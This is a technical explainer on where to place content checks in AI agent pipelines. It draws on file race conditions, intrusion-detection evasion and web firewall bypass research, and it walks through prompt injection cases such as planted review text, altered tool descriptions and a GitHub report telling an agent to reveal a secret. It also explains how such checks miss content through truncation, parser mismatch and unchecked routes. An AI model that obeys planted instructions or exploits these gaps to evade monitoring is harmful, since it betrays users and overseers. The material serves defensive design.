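# Where to place content checks in AI agent pipelines

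## What a content check in an AI agent reads, and when its verdict holds

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and decides on the next step. The tools are ordinary software for fetching web pages, opening files, searching a mailbox or sending money. Much of the data they return comes from strangers, so many organisations add a content check to the pipeline. The check is a rule, a classifier or a second model that reads the data and allows, blocks or flags it. This verdict applies to the data the check received. If the model receives slightly different data, or receives it later, the verdict may be unreliable.

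### The agent loop and the text that enters it

*Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent works in a browser. The agent observes the current page, chooses an action based on the page and the user's goal, applies that action to the live page, and observes the result. It repeats these steps until it finishes the task, gets stuck or stops. Agents with other tools work in much the same way. They break a request into smaller goals and pick a tool call for each, according to *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025). Tool output is anything a tool returns to the agent, such as a web page, an email, a file or a database record.

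In an invented example, an office manager asks an assistant, an agent with a browsing tool and a payment tool, to buy a replacement pump from a supplier if the price is at most $600. In the first turn of its loop, the assistant fetches the supplier's page, which contains specifications, delivery terms, customer reviews and the price, $580. The page is about 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text). In the second turn, the model reads the page, finds that the price is below $600 and calls the payment tool, which sends money from the firm's account.

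The supplier wrote most of that page, but customers wrote the reviews, and the model reads all of it in the same context as the manager's request. Prompt injection is text that someone places in material the model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction. MITRE, an American non-profit, lists this weakness in its public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). The entry, *CWE-1427*, attributes it to applications that build prompts with outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish that data from the developer's directives. Because language models treat every instruction as legitimate, MITRE concludes that a model often cannot pick out the malicious ones. Any outside source that may contain untrusted data is therefore potentially malicious, including an honest supplier's product page with an open review form.

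### Rules, small classifiers and second models

A fixed rule compares data with patterns or limits that a person wrote beforehand. For text, these are usually regular expressions, which are templates for matching strings. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes such rules as fast and highly precise on known attack wording. Rules can also check actions. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a study of where agents fail, they intercept each tool call the agent proposes and either pass it, block it, or return feedback so the agent can correct it. If the agent runs out of retries, the rule blocks the call permanently and alerts a human. For the pump, a rule on the payment tool could refuse any amount above $600. The weakness of fixed rules is that someone has to think of each one in advance. *AgentTrust* (2026) notes that the coverage of one vendor's pattern-matching product depends on the policy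 the user supplies.

Small classifiers learn the distinction from examples. A typical one is Meta's Prompt Guard 2, whose larger version has 86 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the models that drive agents. In *RAISED* (2026), the classifier gives each new tool output its own safety score. The agent receives the output unchanged if it scores 0.5 or more, and otherwise receives only a short notice that the output was removed because an injection was detected. Classifiers handle paraphrase better than rules do, as *Beyond Pattern Matching* reports, but they also raise many false alarms on legitimate questions about prompt injection.

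The third option is a second language model that reads and judges the material. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses one model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to check both an agent's incoming requests and its outgoing answers. Its developers compared this design with a search for similar known cases, a hybrid of search and model, and a purpose-trained classifier. They chose the language model for its balance of speed, simple deployment and performance across different agents. Each check requires an extra model call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that such filters capture nuances of meaning but require significant computation, which is why several research groups have gone back to smaller models.

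Real products mix these approaches, and the choice among them affects cost and accuracy. It doesn't affect the placement problem, because neither a regular expression nor a 30-billion-parameter model can check text that never reaches it.

### The checked copy and the used copy

The checked copy is the data exactly as the content check read it. The used copy is the data exactly as it reaches the model, tool or display that acts on it. In the simplest deployment, the same text goes to the check and then to the model, so the two copies are identical. Most deployments have more software in between, which may shorten, convert, store or refetch the text.

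A single task can also use more than one copy of the content. When the assistant buys the pump, the model uses the text of the page, and the payment tool uses an order, at whatever price the shop charges when it receives the order. A verdict on the page text doesn't cover the order or its price.

Operating systems had this problem decades before language models did. *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) describes the classic case. On Unix, some programs run with the administrator's rights on behalf of ordinary users. Before saving data in a user's file, such a program asks the system whether the user may write to the file with that name. If the answer is yes, it opens the file by name and writes to it. But the system looks up the name afresh at each step. If someone removes the file after the check and gives its name to another one, such as the system's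 password file, the program opens the password file with the administrator's rights. The check was correct for the original file, but the program opened a different one. Several versions of xterm, a widely used terminal program, had this flaw.

Bishop and Dilger give two conditions that must both hold for the flaw to be exploitable. The program must leave an interval between the check and the action that relies on it, and someone untrusted must be able to interfere during that interval. A file in a folder that only the administrator can alter is therefore safe even if the program leaves such an interval. An attacker can interfere by attaching the name to a different object or by altering the contents of the same object. On Unix, a program can guard against the first by opening the file and using its file descriptor, a direct reference to the object that no other process can redirect, but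 the object's contents can still change.

A web address is like a file name in this respect. If the check loads the supplier's page and the agent later loads the same address, the supplier's server may send them different content.

### Four conditions for relying on a verdict

The verdict that needs support is "allow". If a check blocks something harmless because it read the wrong copy, the cost is a delayed purchase; if it allows something on the strength of the wrong copy, the agent acts on material that nobody examined. An "allow" on the checked copy holds for the used copy when four conditions are true:

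1. Completeness: everything in the used copy was in the checked copy.
2. Same form: the two copies have the same form.
3. No change: nothing changed between the check and the use.
4. No bypass: no route to the model or tool avoids the check.

The check is complete if it reads at least everything the model reads. Reading more does no harm apart from some false alarms, but reading less leaves some of the model's input without a verdict. This can happen because the check's context length, the largest number of tokens it can read at once, may be shorter than the agent's. If the check read only the first half of the supplier's page, its verdict doesn't cover the second half, which may well contain the reviews.

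It is harder to judge by eye whether two versions of a document have the same form, because they can look alike to a person and differ to a program. MITRE's catalogue has two entries for the ways this goes wrong. One, *CWE-180*, covers software that validates input before canonicalising it. Canonicalisation, or normalisation, means rewriting data into one standard form so that every later component interprets it alike. In MITRE's example, a program approves a file path because it begins with the name of a permitted folder. The program then converts the path to its standard form, and the converted path, which was never checked, leads outside the folder. MITRE advises developers to decode and normalise input first, then validate the result and avoid decoding it again.

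Problems can arise between two products as well as from the order of steps inside one. MITRE's *CWE-436*, on interpretation conflicts, describes two products that handle the same input differently, so that one acts on a false assumption about the other. MITRE associates this with proxies, firewalls and anti-virus software, and operators of web application firewalls have long dealt with it. A content check in front of a model is open to the same problem, because its verdicts rest on the assumption that the model will read the text as the check did. An agent pipeline may well break that assumption, for instance by giving the check a page's source code and the model only the text extracted from it.

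The catalogue lists interpretation conflicts under a broader heading for bad interactions between components that each behave correctly. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith make a similar point about parsers, the parts of programs that turn raw input into structure. Two parsers that read the same input differently may each appear free of bugs on their own. The differences are hard to find, partly because it is hard to isolate the parser in a large program and to prove two parsers equivalent. A good score for the check in isolation is therefore weak evidence about this condition, and someone has to compare what the check received with what the model received.

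The Unix program broke the no-change condition. The time-of-check to time-of-use gap is the interval between a check and the action that relies on it. MITRE's *CWE-367* defines the weakness as checking a resource whose state can change before it is used, in a way that invalidates the check's result. Agents are prone to this weakness because they reason between observing and acting. Lilienthal and Hong locate the gap between successive tool calls, where one call reads a state and the next relies on that state being unchanged. In a browser, the model can reason for seconds or longer while the page keeps changing.

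Plenty of those changes are harmless, and Jiang and colleagues give a definition that leaves them out. Write *s* for the state of the page and Bind(*a*, *s*) for the button, field or value that an action *a* refers to in that state. The agent is exposed when

*s*(check) ≠ *s*(use) and Bind(*a*, *s*(check)) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*(use)).

Only the second half matters, because the same state always gives the same binding. A new review at the foot of the supplier's page changes the state but leaves the purchase as it was. If the price refreshes from $580 to $640 while the "confirm" button stays in place, pressing the button means something different. In a very similar example from the paper, an agent decides to buy based on a displayed price, and the price changes before the agent confirms.

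MITRE's advice on this weakness is to avoid checking before use at all. It acknowledges that this does not fix the problem, but says it limits "the false sense of security given by the check". Few people who run agents will want to go that far. Still, a check not tied to the moment of use can be worse than none if it leads them to give the agent a larger budget.

The no-bypass condition concerns the layout of the whole system. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) start from the observation that a control can evaluate only the actions that cross the point where it sits. To measure how much this matters, they ran a fixed script of 15 actions through several agent set-ups and compared each control's records with those of the kernel, the core of the operating system. One set-up combined a gateway on the traffic between the agent and its tools with a second layer, the agent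 software's permission checks. Every tool call in the script crossed a check, but the other eight actions took effect without any evaluation. The second layer gave the controls more detail to inspect but brought none of those eight actions under a check.

The script was small and measured outgoing actions, but the same reasoning applies to incoming data. If the firm screens what the browsing tool returns, but the supplier's price list arrives as an email attachment through a mail tool that isn't connected to the check, the model reads the list unchecked.

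### When the right data gets the wrong verdict

A check can meet all four conditions and still judge wrongly. Toyoda and colleagues state that "checked" in their measurements means only that an action crossed a control, not that the control decided correctly. Two rates describe how well a check decides. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful items it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The two usually rise and fall together. If an operator raised the cut-off of the classifier in *RAISED* from 0.5 to 0.7, any output scoring below 0.7 would count as an injection, so the check would flag at least as many attacks as before, and at least as many honest product descriptions.

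Some errors arise because the check was built to detect a different problem. Llama Guard, a family of content classifiers from Meta, sorts text into categories of harm. *AgentTrust* points out that Llama Guard's verdict on a command that would wipe a disk depends on the surrounding wording, when what matters is that the command can't be undone. The purchase shows the same problem more plainly. A prompt-injection classifier could read all 10,000 tokens of the supplier's page, in the form the model reads and at the moment of payment, and correctly find no injection. If the price on the page had risen to $640, the verdict would still be "allow", because the classifier doesn't check prices.

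## Lessons from web application firewalls

A web application firewall is a filter in front of a website that inspects each incoming request and blocks those that look like attacks. Like a content check in front of a model, it screens data that other software will read afterwards. Researchers have measured what happens when the firewall and that software interpret the same request differently, and vendors publish how much of a request their firewalls inspect.

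### One request, two parsers

The supplier in the pump example might run such a firewall to protect its shop. When a customer submits a review, the browser sends a request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to exchange messages. The request contains an address, headers that describe the message, and a body with the customer's name, a rating and the text of the review. The firewall parses the request into named fields and then applies its rules to them. *WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form of a rule as a field, an operator, a value and an action. For example, a rule might block the request if the review field contains a certain pattern. Vendors supply ready-made rule sets, many of which build on the OWASP Core Rule Set, a public collection of generic attack patterns.

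If no rule matches, the firewall forwards the request to the shop's application. It forwards the original request rather than the fields it extracted, so the application parses the bytes again with its own parser. If the two parsers find different start or end points for the review, the firewall tests different text from what the application uses.

Such disagreements can start with the HTTP specification, which *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks* (Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues, 2025) describes as complex and in parts ambiguous. Developers fill the gaps with reasonable choices, but these differ between vendors. A request to a modern website may pass through a load balancer, a cache and a firewall before it reaches the application, and each of these parses the request again.

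### Interpreting traffic as the recipient does

Network security researchers met this problem in the 1990s with intrusion detection systems, which watch copies of network traffic and raise an alarm when they recognise an attack. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that such a monitor has to predict what the receiving computer will do with each packet (a small unit of network data), and that the packets alone don't contain enough information for this. For example, some computers discard packets with faulty checksums, while others accept them. A computer that has run out of memory also discards packets it would normally accept, and the monitor can't easily detect this. The monitor and the receiving computer also get each packet at slightly different times, and the computer's state can change in between.

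Ptacek and Newsham named two kinds of error: insertion, where the monitor accepts data that the recipient rejects, and evasion, where the monitor rejects data that the recipient accepts. Evasion can hide an attack because the monitor's copy is incomplete. Insertion can hide one too, though less obviously, because the extra data can break up the pattern that a rule looks for. Extra text in the checked copy can therefore cause missed attacks as well as false alarms.

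Ptacek and Newsham tested four popular products. None of them detected the test attack when it arrived in fragments, although splitting packets is ordinary on the Internet and receiving computers routinely reassemble them. They warned against reading their table of results as a ranking, since a single bug could make a product fail many tests, and they had only limited access to one of the four. In RealSecure, one of the products, the detection engine reconstructed traffic differently from the separate screen on which administrators could watch a session, so a human reviewer could see something other than what the engine had analysed.

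*Network Intrusion Detection* (Handley, Paxson and Kreibich, 2001) groups the causes into three types. The monitor may analyse a protocol incompletely. It may lack information about how the recipient's software handles a case that the standard leaves open, or about the network between itself and the recipient, which it needs to determine whether a packet will arrive. Careful programming can fix incomplete analysis but not the other two problems, because the traffic doesn't contain the missing information.

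The paper considers three ways to handle ambiguous traffic. An operator can run the detector on the receiving computer, where it has direct access to what that computer accepted. This removes the ambiguity, but every machine then needs its own detector. An operator could instead keep a database of the software on every machine and the layout of the network, which would be an immense task at a large site. Finally, the monitor could follow every possible reading at once, but if each of *k* ambiguous items allows two readings, it may have to track 2^*k* of them. In the paper's example, eight packets offer two candidates for each of four characters, which makes 16 possible texts.

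Their own proposal was a traffic normaliser, a device in the path of the traffic that rewrites it so that only one reading remains. For instance, if a later packet contradicts an earlier one about the same stretch of data, the normaliser can replace the later data with the earlier. The monitor and the recipient then both receive the rewritten version. Rewriting only the monitor's copy would not be enough, because the recipient would still have the ambiguous original and might resolve it the other way.

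Handley and colleagues went through the Internet protocols header by header and found more than 70 such normalisations. Some are harmless because they affect only packets that could not have been correct, but others alter legitimate traffic. For example, each packet carries a counter that limits how many steps it may travel, and if the count is low, the monitor can't determine whether the packet will reach its destination. Raising the counter removes this uncertainty but breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that sends packets with low counts on purpose. They left such choices to each site and warned against giving up a protocol's normal behaviour for a short-term gain. Sites could not simply treat every oddity as an attack either, because real networks carry a fair amount of strange but harmless traffic.

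The position of the normaliser also matters. In the paper's layout, incoming traffic passed through the normaliser before reaching the monitor, but outgoing traffic reached the monitor first. Someone inside the network could therefore send ambiguous traffic past the monitor. The paper suggests adding a second normaliser on the other side of the monitor, or building the monitor into the normaliser.

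### What WAFFLED measured

Akhavani and colleagues extended this line of work to web firewalls. They tested five products (AWS WAF, Microsoft Azure WAF, Cloudflare, Google Cloud Armor and ModSecurity) with default settings, each in front of small applications built with popular web frameworks. Every request carried a plain attack text that standard rules had blocked in preliminary tests. A program varied the structure around the text but not the text itself, so a request that got through pointed to a difference in parsing rather than a gap in the rules.

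The requests used three formats: multipart, XML and JSON. Multipart is used for forms and file uploads and separates the parts of the body with a marker. XML and JSON are general formats for structured data. The researchers counted a bypass only if the firewall let the request pass and the application then recovered the attack text from it. The second requirement matters because most firewalls forward requests they can't parse, but applications often reject such requests. The researchers estimated that under a looser definition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted as bypasses.

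Akhavani and colleagues identified 1,207 distinct bypasses from 373,670 requests: 351 in multipart, 299 in XML and 557 in JSON. They discarded requests that contained changes irrelevant to the result, so dividing the bypasses by the requests doesn't give a success rate. The total also counts combinations of firewall and framework. There are far fewer underlying ideas, which the paper sorts into 24 classes.

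The 1,207 bypasses affected four of the five products. The abstract attributes them to all five, but the paper's table marks AWS WAF as not bypassed, and a later passage refers to the lack of successful bypasses against it. Every framework tested accepted at least one request that a firewall had misread. The results describe the products as they were in 2024. Cloudflare said it was working on a fix, and Microsoft was already replacing the affected rule set with one that addresses the problem.

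To find out whether the results matter outside the laboratory, the researchers checked whether password-reset pages on real websites accept multipart requests even where their own forms use another format. They report that more than 90% do. They started with 100 sites and dropped about half for reasons such as language or a CAPTCHA. They converted only requests in the most common form format, which a little over two-thirds of the remaining sites used, so the percentage seems to rest on perhaps 35 sites. That is enough to show that the practice is common, but too few for a precise figure. Defenders could take the simple measure of configuring an application to refuse formats that its own forms never send.

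The paper's main remedy is a strict normaliser in front of the firewall. Its parser comes directly from the formal grammar in the Internet standards, and the normaliser blocks any request that doesn't fit that grammar. The parser reads a multipart body into a data structure that has room only for the necessary components, and the normaliser writes a new request from that structure. This removes any optional or outdated parts that the structure can't hold. The new request is always well formed, because the structure can't represent a malformed one.

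Akhavani and colleagues tested the normaliser on 63 of the multipart bypasses, drawn from all 12 multipart classes. It rejected 55 and rewrote eight, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all eight. The normaliser also accepted every valid request in a collection taken from the test suites of three software projects. This is good evidence for the method on multipart requests. The abstract's claim that it stops all the bypasses in the paper goes beyond what was tested, since the normaliser doesn't handle XML or JSON, which account for 856 of the 1,207. The researchers describe it as a proof of concept. They also count the AWS result as further support for strict parsing, although AWS WAF may have resisted the attacks for other reasons.

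Topcuoglu and colleagues propose a different remedy that leaves the request as it is. Each server adds a record of how it parsed the sensitive parts of the request, such as the address and the length of the body. The next server compares this record with its own parsing and closes the connection if they differ. They built the scheme for five widely used server technologies. They also explain that a digital signature would not do the same job, because it shows only that the bytes are unchanged, and in many of these attacks two servers parse the same unchanged bytes differently. For a content check, this means that matching hashes (short fingerprints computed from data) for the checked copy and the used copy are strong evidence only if the same parser reads both.

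A rule can ignore part of a request that the firewall has parsed correctly. *CVE-2026-21876 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a bug in the OWASP Core Rule Set. One rule went through every part of a multipart request but kept only the last value for its final comparison, so it could miss a problem in an earlier part even though the firewall appeared from the outside to inspect the whole request. Versions 4.22.0 and 3.3.8 fix the bug.

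### How much of a request the firewall reads

A firewall has to hold a request in memory while inspecting it. Holding back whole requests roughly doubles the transfer time at each server that does so, according to Topcuoglu and colleagues. Vendors therefore inspect bodies only up to a certain size, and if the application accepts larger ones, content past that limit can reach it uninspected.

Cloudflare's firewall used to inspect up to 128 KB of a request body, and less on its cheaper paid plans. Next.js, a framework based on React, a widely used library for building websites, accepts bodies of up to 1 MB by default, so up to seven-eighths of a body could go uninspected. Cloudflare tried to close this gap on 5 December 2025, the same week developers learned of a critical flaw in React. Its *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025) announced that the firewall would inspect up to 1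 MB for every customer.

The rollout indirectly led to an outage of about 25 minutes, which affected customers who account for roughly 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explained the same day that engineers had switched off an internal testing tool because it didn't support the larger limit. They used a system that sends changes to every server within seconds, and on an older version of Cloudflare's software the change triggered a bug that had gone unnoticed for years. Affected websites returned errors until the engineers reversed the change.

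Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) reports a surge in false positives, mainly from two of the firewall's standard rule sets, once the firewall read more of each request. Cloudflare went back to limits of 128 KB for Enterprise customers and 8 KB for the Professional and Business plans, though paying customers can ask for the newer 1 MB limit. Free plans kept the 1 MB limit because they had not seen the same increase in false positives, so by default the firewall reads far more of a request to a free site than of one to a Business customer's site.

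Letting a check read everything the recipient reads can cause more false positives, because longer text gives a pattern more chances to match by accident. Rules tuned on short requests may need retuning before they are usable on long ones. An operator who extends a check without testing it on ordinary traffic may have to withdraw the extension, as Cloudflare did.

When Cloudflare's firewall reads only the beginning of a request, the application still receives all of it. Cloudflare marks requests whose body exceeded the limit, so customers can write a rule for them. The firewall from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, inspects the first 8 KB of a body for some services. For others it inspects the first 16 KB, and customers can raise that limit to 64 KB. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to tools, is in the second group, so these limits already apply to some agent traffic.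 Each AWS rule specifies how to handle longer bodies, using one of three settings. The table shows how each setting treats a 9,000-byte body under an 8 KB limit (8,192 bytes) when the rule's action is to block.

| Setting | What the rule does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Inspects the first 8,192 bytes and leaves the other 808 unread | Blocks the request only if the inspected part matches |
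| Match | Treats the request as a match without inspecting it | Blocks the request |
| No match | Treats the request as harmless under this rule without inspecting it | Leaves the decision to the other rules and the default action |

In the AWS console, an administrator has to choose one of the three options. Outside the console, for example in a script, the default is Continue. If the firewall then allows the request, the application receives all 9,000 bytes.

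The safe setting for oversized requests depends on the rule. Match is safe for a rule that blocks known attacks. But some sites block everything by default and use rules to admit approved requests. There, Match would admit an oversized request without inspecting it, so AWS recommends No match. AWS generally advises adding a separate rule that blocks oversized requests before any other rule runs, with narrow exceptions for requests that have to be long. The firewall still inspects only part of those long requests. AWS also notes that its own managed size rule may block legitimate requests.

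Besides size, the protocol and default settings can also let part of a request escape inspection. AWS doesn't apply body rules to gRPC, a protocol for calls between programs. For HTTP/2, a newer version of the web protocol, its load balancer by default lets the firewall inspect only the data that has arrived so far. AWS recommends waiting for enough data in most cases, but keeps the faster default because some streaming applications would otherwise time out. Oracle's *HTTP Request Body Inspection for Web Application Firewall* describes a product that inspects bodies only if the customer turns the feature on. The customer can then choose to block oversized requests or forward them after a partial inspection.

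The same arithmetic applies to an agent. At about four characters per token, the supplier's 10,000-token page is roughly 40 KB. If the filter on the assistant's browsing tool had an 8 KB limit, it would check about a fifth of the page.

Designers also have to decide what happens when a check breaks down. Ptacek and Newsham called a system "fail-open" if it stops protecting the network but leaves it available, and "fail-closed" if it shuts off access. They considered failing closed the mark of a good firewall. After its outage, Cloudflare announced a move in the other direction for some faults. If a configuration file is corrupt, its software will return to a known good state or pass traffic without scoring it, and some services will probably let the customer choose. This is reasonable for a website that loses money every minute it is offline, but usually not for an agent with access to a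 payment tool, because a wrong "allow" there does more harm than a delay.

### Where the analogy stops

These remedies work because web formats have written grammars. A program can decide whether a multipart body is valid, and two parsers that follow the grammar strictly will find the same fields in it. Natural language has no grammar that determines what a sentence will make its reader do. Normalisation, with some extra care for text meant for a model, can ensure that the check and the model receive the same characters, but not that they interpret them the same way.

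Suppose one review on the supplier's page contains a sentence addressed to AI assistants rather than buyers. The review is a valid form submission with no code in it, so a strict normaliser passes it on unchanged. The shop's firewall is right to allow it, since it does the shop's software no harm. It becomes dangerous when the office manager's assistant reads the page, and by then it is ordinary text in a well-formed document.

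In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, the best-known attack on web applications. SQL is the language applications use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker enters text in a form field, and the database runs part of it as a command. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C argues that a language model has no equivalent, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

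This claim is about current models, and David C presents it as a strong possibility. Developers train models to prioritise instructions from the right source, which can make injections succeed less often. But unlike a parameterised query, this training doesn't work for every input.

This difference also means that an agent depends more on its filter than a web application does. A shop that uses parameterised queries is safe from SQL injection even when its firewall misparses a request, so the firewall is a second line of defence. Models have no equivalent fix to back up a content check. The check is also harder to build, because a model has no fixed parser to imitate. Akhavani and colleagues could send a request to a framework and see exactly which fields it extracted. A model may ignore an embedded instruction in one context and follow it in another, so a single trial is much less conclusive.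 David C is particularly wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an instruction endlessly.

The reply to this argument is that much of the structure around the text can still be enforced, and David C makes much of that case too. In the NCSC post, he recommends safeguards that don't depend on a language model and that limit what the system can do, instead of relying on keeping malicious text out. He cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Since anyone can post a review, the assistant would lose access to the payment tool once it had read the supplier's page. The office manager would then have to approve the order separately, which makes the agent less convenient.

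Strict rules can also be applied to tool calls, which are structured data even when the text that prompted them is not. The $600 limit on the payment tool, for example, works without interpreting the page. Developers can also mark which parts of a prompt are outside data, and David C cites work by Microsoft that found this makes injection harder. Marking is the weaker measure because it depends on the model treating the marked text as data, whereas the payment limit holds even if the model has followed an injected instruction.

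## Tracing the data and choosing where to check it

With a written list of the steps between a source and the model, an operator can tell which copy of the data a check receives and what happens to the data afterwards. The steps usually belong to several products, so someone has to compile the list for each installation.

### An inventory of the data path

The procedure is to follow one real item from its source to the model, saving the data after each step and recording which program carried out the step and with what settings. The table does this for the supplier's page. Both the pump and the figures are invented.

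| Step | What happens to the supplier's page | What to write down |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching | The browsing tool requests the address and receives 300 KB of HTML, and a script on the page then loads the reviews | Final address after any redirects, time, whether scripts ran |
| Decoding | The tool decompresses the reply and turns its bytes into characters | Character encoding, treatment of bytes that don't fit it |
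| Parsing | An HTML parser arranges the characters into headings, paragraphs, tables and reviews | Parser and version |
| Conversion to text | A converter writes out 40 KB of plain text and drops scripts and styling | Which parts it keeps and which it drops |
| Shortening | The tool cuts text after 48,000 characters, so this page stays whole | The limit, and which end it cuts |
| Serialising | The agent software packs the text into a JSON message as the result of a tool call | The fields, and any characters it escapes |
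| Insertion into the prompt template | The software joins the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tool descriptions, the manager's request and the page | The order of the parts, and any labels that mark outside data |
| Splitting into tokens | The model's tokeniser turns the page into about 10,000 tokens | Tokeniser and model version |
| Summarising | After the purchase, the software replaces the page with a 300-word summary to save space | Which model writes the summary, when, and whether any check reads it |

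Next, the operator marks the row after which the check takes its copy. The used copy can differ from the checked copy only through the steps below that mark, or through a second fetch that bypasses the listed steps. Suppose the filter reads the browsing tool's output, which has already been shortened. The next step, serialising, is usually harmless because the receiving program reverses it exactly, which the operator can confirm from the saved copies. Inserting the result into the template adds text that the filter never read, and the summary is a new text. If a customer's review contained a sentence addressed to AI assistants, the summary could repeat it in different words that the filter hadn't checked.

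A filter on the office network would take its copy much earlier, right after the fetch. It would receive 300 KB of HTML, while the model would receive 40 KB of text that two more programs produced from that HTML. The filter might also miss the reviews if it inspected only the first reply and the script loaded them in a later one.

Some steps are easy to overlook because they come from a product setting. Google's *Announcing ADK for Java 1.0.0* describes a plug-in for its Agent Development Kit (ADK), a framework for building agents. The plug-in removes older conversation turns to keep the prompt manageable. In February, Google (2026) added compaction to the Python version, where it can happen in the middle of a run and just before a request to the model. Removing old turns can delete the manager's instruction about the $600 limit while leaving the page in the prompt, even though it adds no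 unchecked text.

Checks may also alter the data. Cloudera's *Guardrails in Agent Studio* covers a product for building agent workflows, in which a check can either block a request or replace sensitive text with a placeholder. If one check masks text, any check that runs after it reads the masked version. Microsoft says its spotlighting feature, which is off by default, re-encodes documents before the model reads them. An operator who turns it on adds a row to the table.

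Each inventory covers one route. The supplier's price list arrives as an email attachment and passes through a different tool with a different converter, so it needs its own table. Tool descriptions and anything the agent loads from memory also need their own tables.

### Six places for a check

A check can run at six points in the agent loop. These points differ in what data is available and how often the agent has to wait.

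| Check point | What a check can read there | What it can't read there | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The manager's request | Everything that tools return later | Once per request |
| Tool descriptions | The name, purpose and parameters of each tool | The request and all tool output | When the agent connects to a tool, and after every change |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and arguments, plus the conversation if the framework supplies it | The result of the call | Once per call |
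| Raw tool output | Everything the tool returned, with its source still known | Text from memory, and summaries written later | Once per call |
| Assembled prompt | All the text the model is about to read | Material that earlier steps dropped, and often the source of each passage | Once per model call, on a prompt that tends to grow |
| Answer | The text the user is about to receive | Most of the material behind it, unless the framework supplies it | Once per answer |

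A check on the manager's message doesn't help with the supplier's page, because the request is harmless and the page hasn't arrived yet. A check on the answer comes too late to stop a payment, though it can still keep confidential data from leaving the system.

The assembled prompt is the most complete of the six, since it includes memory, summaries and tool descriptions as well as the page. But a block there applies to the whole prompt, and the operator may not know which passage caused it. A check on raw tool output can discard one bad item and let the agent carry on. The sample code in *Securing AI agents*, an article by Matsuzaki for the monitoring company Datadog, shows this difference. If the check blocks a tool's output, the code substitutes a short notice and continues the loop, but if it blocks the initial prompt, the run ends with a fallback answer.

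Operators need to define "raw" tool output precisely for each installation. The browsing tool converts HTML to text internally, so a check outside the tool receives only the converted text. To inspect the HTML, the operator would have to put a check inside the tool or on the network.

Tool descriptions should have their own check because the model reads them as guidance on what to do. Many agents get them from other companies' servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Microsoft (2026) warns that changing a tool's description can redirect an agent as effectively as changing its system prompt. In its example, the organisation had approved the tool and its server when it added them, and every later action looked legitimate. Because approval at installation isn't enough, the pipeline could compare each description's hash with the hash of the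 approved version. This would reveal any change, and only changed descriptions would need a new review.

Developers can easily leave these descriptions out by accident. In Matsuzaki's simplified sample code, the model receives the messages, the system prompt and the tool definitions, but the check receives only the messages and the system prompt. A developer who copied that code would have checks at four points in the loop, none of which would cover the tool descriptions.

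Two products can offer a check at the same point but supply it with very different data. In Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed service, AWS runs the loop, and customers can add code mainly in the function that carries out a tool call. As Matsuzaki explains, that function receives the tool's name and arguments but not the conversation. It can't judge whether the call fits the user's request, so the natural thing to check there is the tool's output. Microsoft's Copilot Studio contacts the security product Defender before each tool runs. Microsoft lists the call's parameters, the outputs of earlier steps and the user's context among the data it sends. A check on the pump payment could use those earlier outputs to compare the amount with the price on the page.

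Matsuzaki tested both kinds of architecture with one scenario, in which a user asks an agent to summarise a report on the software site GitHub and the report contains a planted instruction to fetch a secret and reveal it. He turned blocking off in both tests to observe the whole sequence. In the managed agent, a check on the second tool's output detected the dummy secret. In an agent whose developers ran the loop themselves, Datadog's own product ran six checks and flagged four of them, starting with the text of the report. With blocking on, either design would have stopped this attack. A single scenario from a vendor is weak evidence of detection rates, but it shows how much earlier a check can catch an attack if it reads the tool output that carries the instruction.

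The six checks took between 1.46 and 2.16 seconds each, about 10.4 seconds in total. Buying the pump takes the same six: one on the request, two on the tool calls, two on their outputs and one on the answer. The model runs three times (to choose the page, to order the pump and to report back), so also checking each assembled prompt would bring the total to nine checks, which would take 13 to 19 seconds at those speeds. Microsoft reports a much shorter delay for its own service, roughly 50 to 100 milliseconds per check point, which would keep all nine under a second. Part of the difference may come from the amount of text checked, since Datadog's product evaluates the conversation so far at each point. An operator has to measure the delay with prompts of realistic length before deciding which points to check.

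Matsuzaki suggests starting with checks on tool output and the final answer, which is sensible for an agent that only reads and reports. The pump assistant can spend money, so the payment call is a better place for the second check than the final answer.

### What frameworks cover by default

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, offers checks on input, on output and on individual tools. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, an input check runs only for the first agent in a chain, and an output check runs only for the agent that produces the final answer. A tool check runs only on the function tools a developer has attached it to. By default, an input check runs in parallel with the agent, so OpenAI warns that tools may already have run by the time the check finishes.

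Suppose the office assistant has an input check and an output check, and passes purchases to a second agent that reads the supplier's page. The input check reads the manager's request and the output check reads the final confirmation, but no check reads the page. OpenAI advises against relying on agent-level checks in such workflows and recommends putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

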